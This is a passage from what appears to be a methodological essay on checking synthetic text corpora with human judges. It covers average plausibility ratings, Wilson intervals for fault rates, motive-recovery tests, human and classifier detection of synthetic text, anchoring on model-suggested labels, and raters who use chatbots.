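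A model can also be consistently wrong without swapping labels completely. Halterman and Keith's small models applied the everyday meaning of "riot" to a dataset that defined the word more narrowly. Such a model could label a crowd fighting the police as a riot, write convincing reports of such crowds when asked for riots, and recognise its own reports as riots. Hansen defends requiring a good annotator to be able to write examples too, on the grounds that a language model, unlike a person, uses the same network for reading and writing. But because the network is shared, a mistaken idea of what a label means will probably affect both steps in the same way.

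## Checking a synthetic corpus with human judges

A model that checks its own output may repeat its original mistakes, so most builders of synthetic corpora also use human judges. Usually a few judges rate how plausible each item in a sample is, and the builders report the average rating with a measure of how closely the judges agreed.

### What an average rating establishes

*HumanLLM* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical check. To train models to imitate individual people, the researchers started from real users' posts, blogs and product reviews. Llama 3.3 70B turned these into user profiles, short scenarios, and questions about what a user would do or think. A second model, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored the results, and the researchers discarded about 60% of the scenarios and 40% of the questions. They trained on about 1.2 million examples.

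Three graduate students who did not write the paper checked 120 of these examples. Two of them rated each example from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it was highly plausible and contained nothing invented. The average rating was 4.65, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65. Lei and colleagues conclude that the data show "high reliability and strong fidelity to the original human behaviors".

The check rules out a corpus full of nonsense, and the alpha suggests that the students broadly agreed on which examples were worse. But the average doesn't show how bad those examples were. The 240 ratings fell 84 points short of a perfect score. The shortfall could come from 84 ratings of 4, in which case no example has a serious fault, or from 21 ratings of 1, in which case nearly one rating in eleven is the worst possible. The scale also combined two questions, even though a profile can be entirely plausible and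 still give a user a job she never mentioned.

Judges who read examples one at a time can't see what is missing from the corpus. Lei and colleagues kept only posts with detailed personal experiences and inner thoughts, and a later filter removed examples that were too ordinary. If the resulting users are more reflective than real ones, a student who reads 120 of the remaining examples probably won't notice.

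*BASIS* (2026) used a similar check but compared human ratings with model ratings. Experts rated how well a reader could infer each criterion in a scoring guide from the context alone. Their ratings were slightly lower than the model ratings but were at least 4 out of 5 on most criteria.

### Six faults in 120 items

Suppose the students had counted faulty examples instead and found 6 in 120. (Lei and colleagues don't report such a count.) The observed rate is p = 5%, but a different sample of n = 120 would give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a percentage, is

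(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The judges found faults in 5% of the examples they checked, and the interval for the fault rate in the whole corpus runs from about 2% to 10%. In 1.2 million examples, that is between 24,000 and 120,000 faulty ones. Checking four times as many examples and finding the same 5% would narrow the interval to between 3.4% and 7.3%.

A corpus can contain faults even if a sample of it has none. If 2.5% of the corpus were faulty, a sample of 120 would still contain no faults about 5% of the time (0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A fault rate of 2.5% is harmless for many uses, but some faults matter even when they are very rare. Lei and colleagues had a model replace users' home addresses and ID numbers with invented ones. If the model had missed one user in a thousand, a check of 120 users would find no such case 89% of the time, and a corpus with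 282,000 users would expose about 280 people.

These figures assume that the raters notice every fault in the examples they check, but a panel that often disagrees probably misses some. *PADMÉ* (2026), which generates preference data for testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, had three people judge 150 pairs. They split two to one on 49% of the pairs, and their alpha was 0.35. On a filtered set of pairs, alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when the synthetic label replaced one of the people. *PADMÉ* takes this as a sign that the label is more consistent than an individual rater. That may be right, but three people who split on about half of the pairs are also poor judges of when the label is wrong.

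### Recovering what the raters don't know

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues used a stronger design in *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026). They simulated social situations in which one character has a hidden motive. In one, Tomas contacts his old friend Nadia after five years, either because he misses the friendship or because he wants free design work from her. They ran each of the 30 situations 20 times with each of two opposite motives, for a total of 1,200 simulations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played all the characters.

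The researchers had ten people read each of 300 simulation transcripts. The raters chose between the two motives or answered "I don't know", without knowing which motive the simulation had used. The majority chose the correct motive for 97% of the transcripts.

This accounts for only 3,000 of the study's 24,000 annotations. The rest come from a harder task, in which ten people each read 2,100 opening messages from simulated users and tried to identify the motive. They had to rely on the user's account of events, just as the AI assistants that the simulations are meant to test would. The majority identified the motive in 88% of cases. The drop from 97% suggests that some messages leave out details a reader needs. Plausibility ratings would probably have missed this, because a message can sound natural without those details.

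Asking raters to recover hidden information tests more than asking them to rate quality, because their answers can be wrong. Raters who don't read the items can still raise the average quality rating by giving every item a 5, but they will pick the right motive only about half the time, so the results also show whether raters did the reading.

Recovery also detects ambiguous items. Suppose a transcript fits both of Tomas's possible motives equally well. A rater asked whether the label "wants free work" fits will probably say yes, but would have said yes to "misses the friendship" too. A rater who has to choose between them can only guess. *DuplexAct* (2026), a test of spoken-language models, uses the weaker form of the question. Its raters see which action the speaker was supposed to perform and judge whether the speaker performed it.

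*DeepStress* (2026) tests search agents on generated documents, some meant to be factual and others not. In a recovery test, annotators used background material to judge the documents' accuracy. They nearly always recognised the non-factual ones, but they also tended to judge those meant to be factual as non-factual. Either the model had put errors into documents that should have been correct, or the annotators were too suspicious. In both cases, the labels need to be rechecked before anyone relies on them.

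The 97% is high partly because it comes from a majority of ten raters, which is much more accurate than one person. If each rater were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would also be right 97% of the time. The study's raters did better than 80%, with an average agreement of 91%. The figure is also high because the motives were deliberately clear-cut. A model proposed four for each situation, ranging, for example, from strongly romantic to strongly platonic, and the researchers kept only the two extremes.

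A recovery test can give high scores to unrealistic writing. In one transcript, Tomas tells Nadia that he hasn't found a "creative soulmate" like her since they graduated. Someone seeking a favour would usually be less obvious about it, but the exaggeration makes his motive easier to identify. A corpus of caricatures could therefore score very well, so realism needs a separate check.

Taubenfeld and colleagues didn't leave the check to a model because the models that identified the motives almost perfectly from the transcripts could have done so from quirks of the simulation. The human result is better evidence that the motives show in the characters' behaviour.

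The same judges can both recover the intended answers and rate them. For *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote multiple-choice questions about what people in real Reddit debates believed, felt and intended after someone had argued with them. Three computer science students read each person's actual reply, picked one of four answers, and then rated the official answer and the wrong ones. On 40 items, their average kappa was 0.91 for beliefs but 0.62 for emotions, so the check also showed that the emotion questions were less clear.

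Recovery works less well on items that people disagree about. *PersonaHate* (2026) had three people label each of 400 synthetic posts and compared the majority label with labels from six model judges. The two matched on 87% of all posts and on 98% of the 281 posts where all three people agreed. By subtraction, they matched on only about 72 of the other 119, or 61%.

### Telling synthetic from human text

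In another common check, people try to pick out the synthetic texts. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, mixed 500 comments from a simulated version of Reddit with 500 real ones. Forty people judged whether each comment was real and were right 51.9% of the time, which is close to chance. They judged 83% of the real comments and 79% of the synthetic ones to be real. A typical synthetic comment had only about 70 characters, so the judges often had little text to assess.

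People did better with whole conversations. In *LLM Roleplay*, Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych (2024) showed 20 people pairs of chatbot conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. The participants failed to identify the simulated user in 34% of 800 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Mixtral went undetected most often, at 44%, compared with 35% for GPT-4.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants pairs of Reddit discussions of the same length, one real and one written by a language model. Participants picked the real discussion 66% of the time when the other was by GPT-4o and 56% when it was by Llama 3 70B. The most successful participants mostly mentioned style, such as a lack of sarcasm or an overly polished tone.

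In a test of *OSynth* (2026), a corpus of synthetic workplace meetings, 24 people saw a real excerpt next to a synthetic one. They identified the synthetic one 56% of the time, which is close to chance but, as the paper acknowledges, still significantly above it. The rate was 80% for excerpts that a model had written without the corpus's special controls. The test is useful here for comparing these two ways of generating text.

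A test that shows one text at a time needs real texts for comparison. The raters for *PersonaHate* classified 59% of the synthetic posts as human-written. That would be a poor result if they classified 83% of real posts as human-written, as Yukhymenko and colleagues' participants did with real comments, but a good one if they did so for 60%. Ratings need the same comparison. The synthetic posts had an average naturalness of 4.06 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for real posts. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) includes real texts in its design for checking conversations that contain cyberbullying. Raters judge 72 synthetic and 27 authentic excerpts without knowing which are which.

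### Plausible items in an unrepresentative corpus

Someone who judges texts one or two at a time can't see how often each kind of text occurs in a corpus. Suppose that 40% of real complaints to a phone company are about bills, while a synthetic corpus contains only complaints about bills, each as convincing as a real one. A person who reads one of them can only guess whether it is synthetic. A classifier trained on both collections would learn to call every complaint about a bill synthetic. On an equal mix of real and synthetic complaints, it would be right about all the synthetic ones and 60% of the real ones, or 80% overall.

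In general, the best accuracy any classifier can reach on an equal mixture is

accuracy = (1 + D) / 2

Here D is the share of the synthetic texts that would have to be replaced for the two collections to have the same distribution. In the example D is 0.6, so chance-level guessing by human judges doesn't show that D is small.

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this contrast in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*. They trained small models on nearly 88,000 real chats with a telecoms company's technical support. Sixteen colleagues then compared conversations in pairs and judged which was more realistic. On a chess-style rating scale, the best simulator scored 1103 and the real conversations scored 1111. With only 333 votes, that difference could easily be due to chance. But a classifier distinguished the same simulator's conversations from real ones with 97.7% accuracy,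 which implies a D of at least 0.95.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 96% of the time even after a model had translated every conversation into polite English, so the classifiers weren't relying only on typing errors. Veyret and colleagues suggest that the synthetic conversations may seem plausible individually without being representative as a whole.

High accuracy on long texts can exaggerate the problem, though. The real conversations average 20 turns, so a classifier can combine many small clues. On single customer messages, its accuracy for the same simulator was 78%.

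Quality ratings can favour the less human text. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of real customers 4.52 out of 5 and that of customers it had simulated 4.98. The colleagues who judged the conversations found GPT-4o-mini's the least realistic of all. Similarly, Gill et al. found that researchers slightly preferred generated test questions that were easier for models.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, consider human judgement too blunt for checking a synthetic corpus. They had nine open models write replies to social media posts, and a classifier recognised the replies at least 85% of the time. When the researchers tried various prompts and picked the best of 20 candidate replies, accuracy was still 70% to 80%. Picking the replies that were hardest to detect also made them less similar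 in meaning to the real users' replies, so a corpus built only to evade detection can get worse in other ways. The models were mostly small and are now old. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) also reports that generated posts are plausible individually but differ systematically from human ones, and finds that training on human posts brings a model closer to human writing than prompting does.

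Whether a detectable difference between real and synthetic text matters depends on what the corpus is for. A more direct check is to run the intended analysis on both. Yukhymenko and colleagues built a synthetic corpus so that they could study how well models infer personal details, such as age and income, from online comments without exposing real people. They tested 18 models on it and compared the results with an earlier study of real comments. Accuracy was about 10% lower on the synthetic comments, but the models ranked in the same order. This is good evidence that the corpus can be used to rank models on this task, but not that it can be used to measure how much a real comment reveals.

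### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Many projects save time by having people review a model's labels instead of labelling from scratch, but this can undermine the check. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccination and the pandemic, with 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked without help, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels in one of three formats.

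| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's measured F1 (text suggestions) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" (text suggestions) | 4 | 19 |
| Seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66 to 79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose by 0.32 only because the human answer key had moved towards those labels. When Llama 3.1 70B made the suggestions, its own score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The effect appeared even in the format that said the suggestions came from AI. Annotators with suggestions also felt more confident, and they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as annotators without them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The suggestions didn't save time, although an extra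 question about their quality may account for some of the delay.

Some of the suggestions may have been improvements, since twenty labels are a lot to keep in mind and five unassisted crowd workers can overlook some. The experiment can't show which set of labels was better. But a researcher with only the assisted labels can't tell whether the model's suggestions were correct or merely persuasive. Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts or clearer tasks, where the effect may be smaller.

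The experiment is strong evidence for blind labelling, in which people label at least a random part of the data before they see the model's answers. The unassisted group labelled this way, and without their labels the inflated scores would have looked like good performance. Agreement among annotators can't replace a blind sample, because people shown the same suggestion agree more often whether or not it is right.

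In Yukhymenko and colleagues' corpus, GPT-4 attached 4,748 labels to the comments, and the researchers kept 4,072 of them, or 86%, after a manual review. They present this close match as evidence that automatic labelling works, but some of it may come from their anchoring on GPT-4's labels. The published corpus is better protected against this, because the researchers kept only final labels that matched the profile behind each simulated commenter.

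If reviewers have to see the labels, a researcher can plant some wrong ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 60 of 100 planted errors and correctly report errors in 3% of the other items. The true error rate is then probably around 5%, if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Raters who use models themselves

Paid raters may also use a chatbot to do the work, as many Mechanical Turk workers apparently did in 2023. When they do, some of the supposedly human ratings come from another language model.

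Suppose people would confirm 75% of a corpus's labels and a chatbot would confirm 95%. If 30% of the ratings come from the chatbot, the measured confirmation rate is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 95% = 81%. Raters who use the same chatbot will also agree with each other more often than they would if they judged the labels themselves.

Attention checks are a weak defence against raters who use chatbots. *OSynth* and Bouleimen et al. used them to exclude careless participants, but a capable model can pass them easily. Nakamura et al. blocked copying and pasting, which makes consulting a chatbot slower but not impossible. Supervised raters are safer but cost more, so a project that relies on them will probably check fewer items and have a wider margin of error.

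### What reporting guidelines require

Guidelines increasingly call for a human check in any study that uses a model's output. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025, last revised June 2026) sets out eight rules agreed by 22 researchers. The seventh is to validate a model's output against human judgement. Others are to report the exact model version and settings, document the prompts, and include an open model as a baseline. Each rule separates what researchers must do from what they should do, and the requirements vary with the model's role, such as annotator, judge or simulated participant.

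A review of 85 software engineering papers about language models, cited by Baltes and colleagues, shows why such rules are needed. Of the 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the published results.

Baltes and colleagues also warn that combining several human judges, model judges and other evidence makes a finding more credible but doesn't prove that any one judge is valid. Guidelines in other fields can be less demanding, and one set for human–computer interaction research recommends only a "modest technical evaluation" on representative inputs.

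Baltes and colleagues focus on what to report and leave the design of particular kinds of study to other guidance. A paper can therefore fully describe a weak human check, but the description lets readers notice the weakness. Lei and colleagues, for example, reported the number of examples, the raters' background, the scale and the alpha, so readers can work out how many serious faults there could be despite an average rating of 4.65.
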